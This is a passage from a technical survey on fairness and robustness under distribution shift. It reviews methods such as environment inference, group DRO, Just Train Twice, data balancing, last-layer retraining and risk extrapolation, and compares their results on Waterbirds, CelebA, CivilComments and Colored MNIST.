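IRM requires an environment label for each example, just as group DRO requires group labels. Creager and colleagues' method, environment inference, is designed to recover environment labels from the mistakes of a standard model.

The developer first trains a reference model, usually with ERM, and freezes it. The developer then splits the training examples into two environments, searching for the split that makes the reference model violate IRM's condition as badly as possible, so that examples with the same prediction have very different labels in the two environments. Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

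Colored MNIST shows why this can work. ERM learns to predict the label from colour. In the original training environments, 20% of green images have a positive label in one and 10% in the other, a difference of 10 points. The search can increase this difference by putting every image whose colour matches its label into one environment and the rest into the other. The share of positive labels among green images is then 0% in one environment and 100% in the other, the largest difference possible. Training a model to be invariant across this split strongly penalizes reliance on colour.

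The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CivilComments and average test accuracy for the other two datasets, all in percent.

| Data set | ERM | Inferred environments | Known groups or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1 | 78.8 | – |

On Waterbirds, environment inference achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that group DRO gets from true group labels, and it put most of the birds on unusual backgrounds in the same environment. However, the final models on Waterbirds and CivilComments were trained with group DRO, so these results support the search for groups more than they support IRM.

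The 5.4-point gain on CivilComments also has a simpler explanation, which is that the method balanced toxic and non-toxic comments rather than discovering a hidden group. To save computation, Creager and colleagues split the comments by whether the reference model got them right, and they chose the reference model by its effect on worst-group validation accuracy. The chosen model gave every comment the same prediction, so its errors were all the comments of one class, and the method reduced to group DRO with the label as the group.

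Adult-Confounded is the most relevant of the four to fairness. Creager and colleagues resampled the Adult income data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had a high income in training, and reversed these shares in the test data. A model that infers sex and uses it to predict income will fail badly on the test data. Lahoti and colleagues' adversarially reweighted learning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for environment inference. In a separate comparison, removing the invariance penalty lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and using random environments lowered it to 17.6%. These results are optimistic, because 20 settings of each method could be tried on the test data. The reversal is also far more extreme than most changes in a real population, so the data set is more useful for checking what a model relies on than for predicting how accurate it will be.

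Environment inference depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is colour. When they flipped more than 20%, colour was the better predictor in training, ERM relied on it, and environment inference matched or beat IRM. When they flipped fewer than 10%, ERM relied on the digit instead. Environment inference then produced environments that led the new model to ignore the digit, and it failed even though ERM did well. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level.

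The method helps if standard training has learned the wrong pattern and can do harm if it hasn't. To tell which is the case, a developer needs to know something about what will change, for example from validation data from a different place. The amount of training given to the reference model also matters. On Waterbirds, a reference model trained for a single pass worked better than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn easy features like the background first.

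### Where equal error rates give robustness

In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) connect distribution shift to separation, a slightly stronger form of equalized odds. Separation requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group among people with the same true label. They show that, for some tasks, separation guarantees risk invariance, which means that a model's average loss stays constant when the population changes in a certain way.

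Their example is the detection of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. A prediction task is anti-causal if the label helps to cause the input, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. The argument makes several assumptions:

- Pneumonia and sex both affect the image and may be correlated, but neither causes the other.
- Everything that pneumonia does to the image appears in features that sex does not affect, and a model could in principle extract those features.
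- Only the proportions of men and women among ill and healthy patients change, while the overall share of ill patients stays the same.

To train such a model, the developer also needs examples of every combination of sex and illness that will appear in use.

Let R<sub>v,y</sub> be the average loss for patients of sex v with true label y. The assumptions imply that this number doesn't change between populations. The overall loss is

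$$R=\sum_{y}P(y)\Big[P(\text{woman}\mid y)\,R_{\text{woman},y}+P(\text{man}\mid y)\,R_{\text{man},y}\Big].$$

Separation makes the losses of women and men equal for each y. Because the proportions inside the brackets add up to 1, they then have no effect on R, which is the same in every population of this kind.

Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a model that satisfies separation misdiagnoses 20% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients, whatever their sex. Its error rate is 13% regardless of how many of the ill or healthy patients are women. A second model has learned to associate women with pneumonia. It misdiagnoses 10% of ill women, 40% of ill men, 30% of healthy women and 5% of healthy men. If 90% of the ill are women and 90% of the healthy are men, its error rate is about 9%, and it looks like the better model. If those proportions reverse, its error rate rises to about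 30%.

The converse isn't quite true, because a risk-invariant model can violate separation. Its average losses can be equal for men and women even if one sex gets consistently mediocre predictions and the other gets a mix of very good and very bad ones. But Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant model, which predicts from the features that sex does not affect, always satisfies separation. They call the two criteria nearly equivalent in practice.

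One experiment used 21,232 X-ray studies from a public collection. Its training data left out many healthy women so that 90% of ill patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. In the six test populations, those shares ranged from 10% to 95%. A standard network did best on data like its training data but quickly got worse as the link between sex and illness weakened or reversed. Models that came closer to equalized odds also had a more stable loss.

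The most successful method weighted the training examples so that sex and illness were uncorrelated, then penalized differences between the representations of men and women, rather than imposing separation directly. With these proportions, an ill man counts 6.6 times as much as he otherwise would. A more direct method compared men and women separately among the ill and the healthy, but each training batch had few examples for each comparison, so the estimates were noisy. Here a method designed for robustness produced a fairer model than one designed for fairness, which supports the practical reading. The evidence is limited because the researchers created the imbalance themselves and all the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Other researchers later examined whether a model stays fair when it is moved to a new hospital, where several things change at once.

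In the workshop version of their paper, Makar and D'Amour say that fairness "can be motivated entirely on the basis of achieving better performance". This holds for a developer who expects the association between sex and illness to change, but one who expects it to stay the same would still lose accuracy by imposing separation. Their later version adds that this motivation is incomplete, because decisions about fairness must also consider how people will use a model and what harm it could do.

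The assumptions also rule out many tasks. Heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so a model can't find features of the condition that age does not affect. The connection between fairness and robustness also changes when the input causes the label, as when a model predicts heart disease from environmental risk factors. In some of those cases, demographic parity is the criterion compatible with robustness, according to earlier work that Makar and D'Amour cite. In the X-ray case, demographic parity conflicts with robustness. If pneumonia is more common among women, a good model will give women higher scores on average, and a model that isn't allowed to do so has to use sex to lower women's scores. In the experiment, the model trained for demographic parity did use sex this way, in the opposite direction from the standard network, and was less robust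 than the best model.

### Criteria that cannot all hold

Farnadi, Liao and Creager (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, list demographic parity, separation and sufficiency as criteria that a model cannot generally meet together. For a yes-or-no decision, one line of algebra shows the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Let t be the share of qualified people whom the model accepts, f the share of unqualified people it accepts and π the share of the group that is qualified. Among those it accepts, the qualified share is

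$$\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Separation requires t and f to be the same in every group. If π differs between groups, this fraction differs too, unless t or f is zero. This is why a larger share of those admitted were qualified in one group than in the other, even though the earlier admissions rule satisfied equalized odds.

The same conflict exists between the corresponding methods for distribution shift. IRM requires sufficiency and class-conditional invariance requires separation, so an imperfect model can't fully achieve both if the label is more common in some environments than in others. This conflict doesn't show up in Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues note that class-conditional methods could in principle solve it as well as IRM does, because the labels and digit shapes are equally common in every environment, but that these methods would fail if the distribution of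 digits changed. No method can therefore be robust in a way that satisfies every parity criterion, and a developer has to decide which relationship is likely to stay stable.

Parity also conflicts with minimax fairness. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% on two groups, and another has 22% on both. The first is better by the minimax criterion and the second by parity in error rates, although the second is worse for both groups. The second model's overall error rate is invariant to changes in the mix of the two groups, but it is always higher than the first model's, which stays between 10% and 20%.

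Colored MNIST has almost the same pattern, but there the model with equal error rates across training environments is the better choice. A model that predicts from colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, while one that predicts from the digit has an error rate of 25% in both. In the test environment, the colour model's error rate rises to 90% and the digit model's stays at 25%. The colour model's unequal training error rates were a sign that it relied on a correlation that changes between environments.

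Minimax training is therefore enough if future data will be a mixture of the training groups, and equal errors add no protection in that case. Otherwise, equal performance across the training environments can indicate that a model has learned relationships that will hold in new ones. It is weak evidence on its own, because levelling down (making a model worse on the groups it serves best) also produces equal errors.

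Choosing a large enough uncertainty set removes part of this conflict. IRM's stated goal is to minimize the highest loss over all possible environments. This is the DRO formula with a much larger set than the mixtures of the training groups. If that set includes an environment where colour usually predicts the wrong label, the minimax solution also relies on the digit rather than the colour. But the developer has no data from most of the environments in the set.

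Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, turned this observation into a theory. Their method discards every representation whose variability or relationship to the label differs between training environments, then picks the most accurate predictor from those that remain. They prove that an ideal version with access to all environments has the lowest possible worst-case error over a broad class of problems. Under a further condition on the available models, it is also calibrated in every environment. A worst-case guarantee can therefore hold together with one parity criterion, calibration, even for groups that supplied no data. The result doesn't provide equal error rates or equalized odds.

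The version that a developer can use has the same properties only if the training environments are diverse enough, meaning that every representation that would fail in some unseen environment already differs between at least two training environments. If colour matched the label in exactly 80% of images in both training environments, a developer could not tell from the data that colour was unreliable. The filter can also be too strict. In the cause-and-effect example, it would discard X<sub>1</sub>, the stable cause, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Li and Zhang note that a solution always exists if the average label is the same in every environment, but that condition often fails for demographic groups, which can differ in how often they repay loans or develop a disease.

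## Tests on spurious correlations, 2021 to 2026

Most of group DRO's improvement on photographs of birds and faces came from giving every group equal weight. From 2021, other researchers asked whether developers needed DRO at all. The answer affects what the link between fairness and distribution shift means in practice.

### Training twice

Unlike group DRO, Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not need a group label for every training example. The developer trains a model with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, notes which training examples the model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with ERM on a data set in which each of those examples appears λ times (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*).

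The method assumes that the first model relies on the spurious correlation and so mostly misclassifies examples where the correlation fails. On Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training photographs show a bird on the unusual background for its kind. If the first model got exactly those wrong, a λ of 20 would turn them into 4,800 examples, about as many as the other 4,555, which would roughly balance the backgrounds without the developer having to label them.

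The method can go wrong if the first model has already learned the right features, as can Creager and colleagues' environment inference. It also gives extra weight to mislabeled examples, as DRO without group labels does.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels in practice. The developer has to choose λ and when to stop training the first model, and Liu and colleagues based these choices on worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

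### Balanced data as a rival to DRO

Idrissi and colleagues compared ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four ways of balancing the data. Each balances either the classes, such as blond and dark hair, or the groups, such as blond men and blond women. It does this either by discarding examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest (subsampling) or by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting).

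For every method and data set, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and trained each combination five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. They then picked the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. Its last column shows the average when they instead picked models by overall validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

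| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, no group labels for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
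| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO had the highest average, but its lead over group subsampling came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Among the methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Subsampling was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

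ERM did surprisingly well. With a wider search and selection by worst-group accuracy, it reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% for standard ERM and 63.7% after some tuning. Group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA in their tuned comparison, but by only 1.6 and 7.2 points here. On MultiNLI its advantage hardly changed, at 11.3 points in the original paper and 10.4 here. Much of the earlier gap on the image data sets therefore reflected how carefully ERM had been tuned and which measure had been used to tune it.

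Balancing only the classes also worked well on CelebA, even though it leaves the spurious correlation in place. In the training data, 2% of men and 24% of women are blond. Giving blond and dark-haired people equal total weight raises those shares to about 11% and 65%, so men are still much less likely to be blond. Yet worst-group accuracy was 82.9%, only 4 points below group DRO. Much of the apparent gender problem on CelebA is due to a shortage of blond people in the data.

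Subsampling by class did badly, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suspect it often discards the few examples of the worst group when it shrinks a large class.

### Group labels for choosing a model

The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on group labels in the validation data. Without them, averages fell by 10.4 points (group subsampling) to 24.4 points (class subsampling). ERM with group labels only for model selection scored 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels only for training scored 65.6%. Model selection also needs fewer labels, because validation sets are smaller than training sets. CelebA's validation set is about an eighth the size of its training set.

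Overall accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because a small group barely affects it. If a model's accuracy on CelebA's blond men rises from 40% to 90%, its overall accuracy rises by about 0.4 points. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an extreme case in which Just Train Twice reaches 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when developers select the model with group labels, but 40.6% when they don't. The lower figure is below the 44.6% that Luo and colleagues report for ERM.

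Yang and colleagues found a partial solution using SubpopBench, their benchmark of 20 algorithms and 12 data sets, for which they trained over 10,000 models. On six of the data sets, they compared ways to decide when to stop training without group labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower, on average, than the best stopping point did. Stopping at the highest accuracy for the worst class reduced that gap to 1.8 points. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points.

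A developer always knows the classes, so this rule needs no extra information. It works when the worst group's errors lower the accuracy of a whole class, as happens when a model misses a rare disease. It can't help if a model is right for 98% of men and 80% of women in both classes and there are many more men than women. A model that did better for women but slightly worse for men might then have a lower accuracy in both classes.

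### Why balancing can match DRO

Group DRO and balancing are more similar mathematically than they appear. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under technical conditions, a group DRO solution is also a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of the group losses. Group DRO can therefore be seen as ERM on a new mixture of the groups that the algorithm chooses. Balancing amounts to guessing that the right mixture has equal shares. Słowik and Bottou analysed the relation between DRO and the choice of data in 2021, and Idrissi and colleagues cite their work to explain why group DRO and reweighting behaved so similarly.

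Equal shares are a good guess on Waterbirds because half the birds on each background are then waterbirds, which makes the background useless for prediction. Group subsampling keeps only 56 photographs from each of the four groups, or 224 in total, and still reaches 89.1%. The network had already learned to recognize objects from a large collection of other images, so it needs few examples to tell the birds apart. Idrissi and colleagues take this result as a sign that the benchmarks may be too easy or that reweighting makes poor use of the full data.

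MultiNLI is different because only about 7% of its sentence pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model can't get far by looking for negation and has to learn a good deal about language. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest would leave 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing a fairly mild spurious correlation. Reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model trains on the rare examples repeatedly and never reaches many of the common ones. Group DRO adjusts the weights according to each group's loss, so it doesn't have to balance the groups fully.

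Giving an example extra weight has little effect once a large network has memorized it, but discarding data can change what the network learns. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by training with only weak penalties on large parameters and without early stopping. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains how removing training data can lower worst-group error for linear classifiers that separate the data perfectly. With long training, such a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. Removing examples can move this boundary, but giving them different positive weights does not, because the boundary depends only on the closest examples.

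Suppose each example is a single number, and the two classes have averages of −4 and 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The fairest boundary is 0. If the first class has 10,000 examples, its highest will typically be about 3.85 above its average, at −0.15. If the second class has 100 examples, its lowest will be about 2.5 below its average, at 1.5. The boundary then falls halfway between these two examples, near 0.67, which is too close to the small class. Cutting the large class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to about 0 and reduces the small class's error rate by a factor of about 14.

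The effect of subsampling depends on the tails of the data. If the values in each class are spread evenly over a fixed range, a moderately large sample has almost the same extremes as a larger one. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling makes no difference in this case. They obtain similar results for groups within balanced classes, where group imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it.

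### Retraining the last layer

Most of a neural network's layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to make a prediction. In 2023, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed keeping the features of a network trained with ERM and retraining only the last layer on a small set of data with equal numbers from each group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use a version that gives the groups equal weight. If φ(x) is the list of features and m the number of groups, the new weights w minimize

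$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(w\cdot\varphi(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\gamma\|w\|^2,$$

where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples from group g and γ controls the penalty on large weights.

Last-layer retraining reaches 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. The features of an ERM network trained on Waterbirds must already describe the bird, because no choice of last-layer weights could reach this accuracy using only features of the water and forest. The original last layer must therefore give the bird features too little weight relative to the background features. A developer can correct the weights in minutes and needs group labels only for the small retraining set.

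Wang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. They trained networks on Waterbirds in four ways, some with elaborate penalties based on IRM. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they retrained the last layer and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. A variant with no penalty reached 90.7% after retraining.

The balanced examples should be ones the network has not already trained on. When Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer on training photographs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% when they retrained it on validation photographs. The difference was under 2 points on CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 photographs, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, saw the same problem in small data sets. Their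 networks usually classified the balanced training examples perfectly before retraining, so there was almost no loss left to reduce.

### Which kinds of shift improved

SubpopBench shows how far these results extend beyond a few well-known data sets. Yang and colleagues describe each input by core features, which determine the label, and by attributes a, such as a background or a patient's sex. They then split the chance of a label into three factors:

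$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

They assume the first factor stays the same between training and use. The second changes if an attribute is spuriously correlated with the label, rare in training, or missing altogether. The third changes if some classes are rare in training.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of balancing the data either while the network learns its features or while it learns its last layer. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ERM.

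| Kind of shift | Balancing while learning features | Balancing while learning the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two kinds of shift, ERM's features are good enough and a better last layer helps a lot. For rare attributes, the features need to improve, and balancing them helps only slightly. Nothing in the table helps with unseen attributes, which resemble the new environments of domain generalization.

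The result for rare attributes is discouraging for fairness, because a minority group can be a rare attribute without any spurious correlation. An example is a group that makes up 5% of patients and has the same rate of disease as everyone else. Yang and colleagues classify MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays, as having only this kind of shift. Without group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy on it was 68.6%. The best of the 16 alternatives in the main results scored 68.7%, and most did worse than ERM.

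DRO did not stand out in this comparison. Across all 12 data sets, again without group labels, CVaR averaged 57.8% and ERM 59.9%. Group DRO averaged 64.5% when it used the classes in place of group labels, and drawing equally from each class gave 64.3%. Two methods that retrain the last layer did best, with 66.2% and 66.1%. Group labels in training greatly improved group DRO but made no difference to ERM or Just Train Twice, which don't use them.

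Networks pretrained on larger and more varied image datasets also had consistently higher worst-group accuracy. This suggests that more data can produce better features, but developers can't tell from this result which groups will benefit.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model detects 60 of them and raises 18 false alarms. Its accuracy is 60% on the ill and 98% on the healthy, and 77% of its alarms are right. A second model detects 85 of the ill but raises 135 false alarms. Its accuracy is 85% on both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher, but only 39% of its alarms are right. If each alarm leads to a painful test, the first model may be the better choice. A model that is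 fair by the minimax standard can therefore be unsuitable in medicine, because worst-group accuracy does not measure precision.

### Harder tests and unbalanced mixtures

Most tests of group DRO give it at least dozens of examples from each group, and often validation data with many more. Delzer and Bender tested harder cases, using five image datasets, four of them in two versions, for nine tests in total. Each version of those four had 800 training images and 200 validation images. A feature irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark or the colour of a tissue stain, matched the label in up to 98% of cases. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

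Worst-group accuracy averaged 22% across the nine tests for the uncorrected models, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after group DRO. These results understate what both methods can do. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to models that had already finished ERM training, so little loss remained for it to reduce. They also retrained the last layer on training images because they could not spare any others.

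A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of model depended largely on chance. In several cases, group DRO did better with imperfect labels from an automatic tool than with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute this mostly to unreliable model selection.

The best method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, averaged 63%. It alters an image until the model changes its prediction, and an expert then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Bender helped develop this method. In the experiments, a model trained on balanced data stood in for the expert. The other methods had no such source of information, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of expert knowledge than of the weakness of DRO.

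In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned whether balancing the groups is the right target. For each of four data sets, they trained models on 343 mixtures of the groups. Many unbalanced mixtures gave about the same average accuracy across groups as the balanced mixture, and some gave higher accuracy.

Their theory offers a reason. It treats the core feature and the spurious feature as normally distributed around values that depend on the group. If a classifier gives the spurious feature τ times the weight of the core feature and has no bias towards either class, its accuracy within a group is

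$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right).$$

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> measure how clearly the core and spurious features show, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The sign is plus where the spurious feature agrees with the label and minus where it doesn't.

Pan and colleagues set both m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> to 2. A balanced mixture has a τ of 0 and gives 92.1% accuracy in every group. With a τ of 0.1, accuracy is 93.9% in the common groups and 89.7% in the rare ones. The average of 91.8% puts this mixture in the top tenth of those they considered. Its average is 0.3 points below that of the balanced mixture, but its worst-group accuracy is 2.4 points lower, so a mixture can nearly match the balanced one on average group accuracy and still be noticeably worse by the minimax standard.

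Pan and colleagues' method calculates which change in the mixture of groups would raise average group accuracy fastest, but they also measured its effect on the worst group. On one skewed version of Waterbirds, aiming for the recommended mixture instead of a balanced one raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 54.1% when they repeated rare examples, and from 83.7% to 84.8% when they discarded common ones. Unbalanced mixtures also worked about as well as balanced ones for last-layer retraining, which is useful when minority examples are expensive to collect, as with a rare skin cancer.

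### Results in 2026

Wang and colleagues collected published results for three of the standard data sets and added results for their own method, ProME. ProME splits the training data into two halves by how well each example fits its class, and penalizes differences between the halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network and picks the best version. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for some of these methods and for SAGE, by Luo and colleagues.

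| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | – |
| Group DRO with inferred groups | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing the model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing the model | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | Retraining and choosing the model | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
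| ProME | Retraining and choosing the model | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

These numbers come from different papers with different amounts of tuning. The ERM row averages 59.1%, while Idrissi and colleagues' ERM models average 75.5% on the same data sets. Just Train Twice averages 79.0%, which is 19.9 points above the first ERM average and 3.5 above the second. The second comparison is fairer because both methods in it use group labels to choose a model.

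Two methods in the table use no group labels and come close to group DRO. SAGE sorts the training images into clusters and trains an image generator to imitate each cluster. It then adds synthetic images of the rare clusters to the training data and makes a balanced synthetic set for retraining the last layer. Luo and colleagues claim only that obvious features such as backgrounds tend to separate the clusters, not that the clusters are the true groups. SAGE works best when the spurious feature is also one of the most visible.

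### What it takes to know the groups

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, point out that in many real applications nobody has labelled the groups or knows how they arose. The high scores achieved without group labels only partly address this problem, because researchers already know which groups matter on Waterbirds and CelebA. A method that found different groups would score badly and might never be published, but a developer with new data can't check a method this way.

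Delzer and Bender used an automatic tool to find the groups in their images. On a version of CelebA, they wanted it to separate men from women, but it often sorted the photographs by background colour. On tissue slides from two hospitals, it picked out images with a black bar across them. Either pattern could have been a real spurious correlation in the sample, and the researchers could tell that it wasn't the one they were trying to correct only because they knew the data.

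In practice, then, a developer's knowledge of the groups matters more than the use of DRO. A developer who has group labels for a validation set can tune ERM, balance the data or retrain the last layer, and will do about as well as with group DRO on most of these benchmarks. The same steps apply whether the groups are demographic or are defined by image backgrounds that might become more common. In that limited sense, one approach serves both fairness and robustness. DRO is only one way to carry it out, and MultiNLI is the main benchmark where it was clearly the best.

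For fairness, a developer usually knows which groups to protect but may not be allowed to record who belongs to them. For distribution shift, recording an image's background or the hospital it came from is rarely a legal problem, but the developer has to guess which attribute will matter later. A model tuned for the demographic group on which it performs worst isn't specifically protected against a new scanner, and testing it on different scanners won't reveal poor results for an ethnic minority.

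Even when groups are known, measuring a model's accuracy on each one requires enough validation examples. If the true accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from n examples has a standard error of √(0.16/n), which is 28 points with two examples, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. Many of the differences between methods in this field are smaller than that, so a developer with only a few dozen labelled examples of a minority group is unlikely to be able to tell which method works best for that group.

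## Tests on environments absent from training, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers compared group DRO and the invariance methods with ERM in environments absent from the training data. Group DRO almost never outperformed ERM.

### Where the guarantee ends

Suppose a tumour detector is trained on slides from two hospitals. Laboratories stain tissue before they photograph it, and the strength of the stain varies. Hospital A's slides range in darkness from 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hospital B's from 0.4 to 0.6. The detector gets 8% of A's slides wrong and 12% of B's. If a share *p* of future slides comes from A and the rest from B, the error rate is 12 − 4*p* percent, so it can't exceed 12%.

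A third hospital then uses the detector on slides with a darkness of 0.8. No mixture of A and B contains slides this dark, so the group DRO objective does not depend on how the detector classifies them. Two detectors could have the same error rate on every mixture even if one misreads 10% of the dark slides and the other 50%. The error bound that Mohri and colleagues proved for inexact mixtures is uninformative here, because the new data are as far from every mixture as possible.

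Group DRO might still help the third hospital by luck. If B has more errors because its slides are darker, extra weight on B could train the detector to handle dark stain. But the extra weight may do nothing for the third hospital if B has more errors because its tumours are a rarer type.

### Extrapolating beyond the mixtures

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, tried to reach beyond mixtures. They assume that future environments will differ from the training environments in the same ways that these differ from each other, only more strongly. Their method, risk extrapolation, keeps the group DRO objective but allows negative weights, down to a limit λ<sub>min</sub>:

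$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e R_e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta).$$

R<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment e, and m is the number of training environments. Setting λ<sub>min</sub> to 0 gives group DRO.

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Weighting the training environments by 8 and −7 gives the test environment exactly, since 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10. Group DRO favours colour on this dataset, but risk extrapolation needs weights of only 2 and −1 to favour the digit. With those weights, the colour model's training error rates of 20% and 10% combine to 30%, while the digit model's rate stays at 25%.

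The method therefore favours equal losses, even if this means a higher loss in the easiest environment. Krueger and colleagues found that a simpler version, which adds a multiple of the variance of the environments' losses to their sum, was more stable. They point out that fairness researchers had already proposed the difference between two groups' losses as a measure of unfairness. The method uses equal losses to cope with new environments, rather than treating them as the goal, as fairness research does.

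On Colored MNIST, the simpler version reached 68.7% test accuracy, compared with 22.3% for group DRO. The settings came from earlier work that had tuned them on the test environment, so a developer without data from that environment could not rely on this result.

Risk extrapolation also covers only the kinds of difference found among the training environments. In the stain example, weights of 2 on B and −1 on A give pale slides a negative probability and still give slides with a darkness of 0.8 zero probability. Equal losses might lead the detector to ignore the stain, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Krueger and colleagues add that the method can't distinguish a poorly fitted environment from one with noisier labels. It may then level down again, making predictions worse in the other environments without improving them in the noisy one.

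### How many environments invariance needs

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses across environments identify the causes of the label in a linear model, but the proof requires three different interventions on every input. If each environment changes a single input, a model with 100 inputs would need 300 environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that this need for many environments is hard to avoid. In their setting, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for *d* others, such as stain or background. If the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features when there are more than *d* training environments. With *d* or fewer, the best solution to the IRM objective generally relies on the varying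 features too, even with unlimited data from each environment.

An example with two varying features shows why. Suppose they average 3 and 1 among ill patients at one hospital, and 1 and 3 at another. Among healthy patients the signs are reversed, and the spread is the same everywhere. The sum of the features averages 4 among ill patients at both hospitals, so it looks as stable as a real sign of disease. At a new hospital, both features might average −2 among ill patients, and a model that relies on the sum would wrongly classify them as healthy. Data from a third training hospital would usually expose the problem. But images can have hundreds of varying features, and developers rarely have data from hundreds of hospitals.

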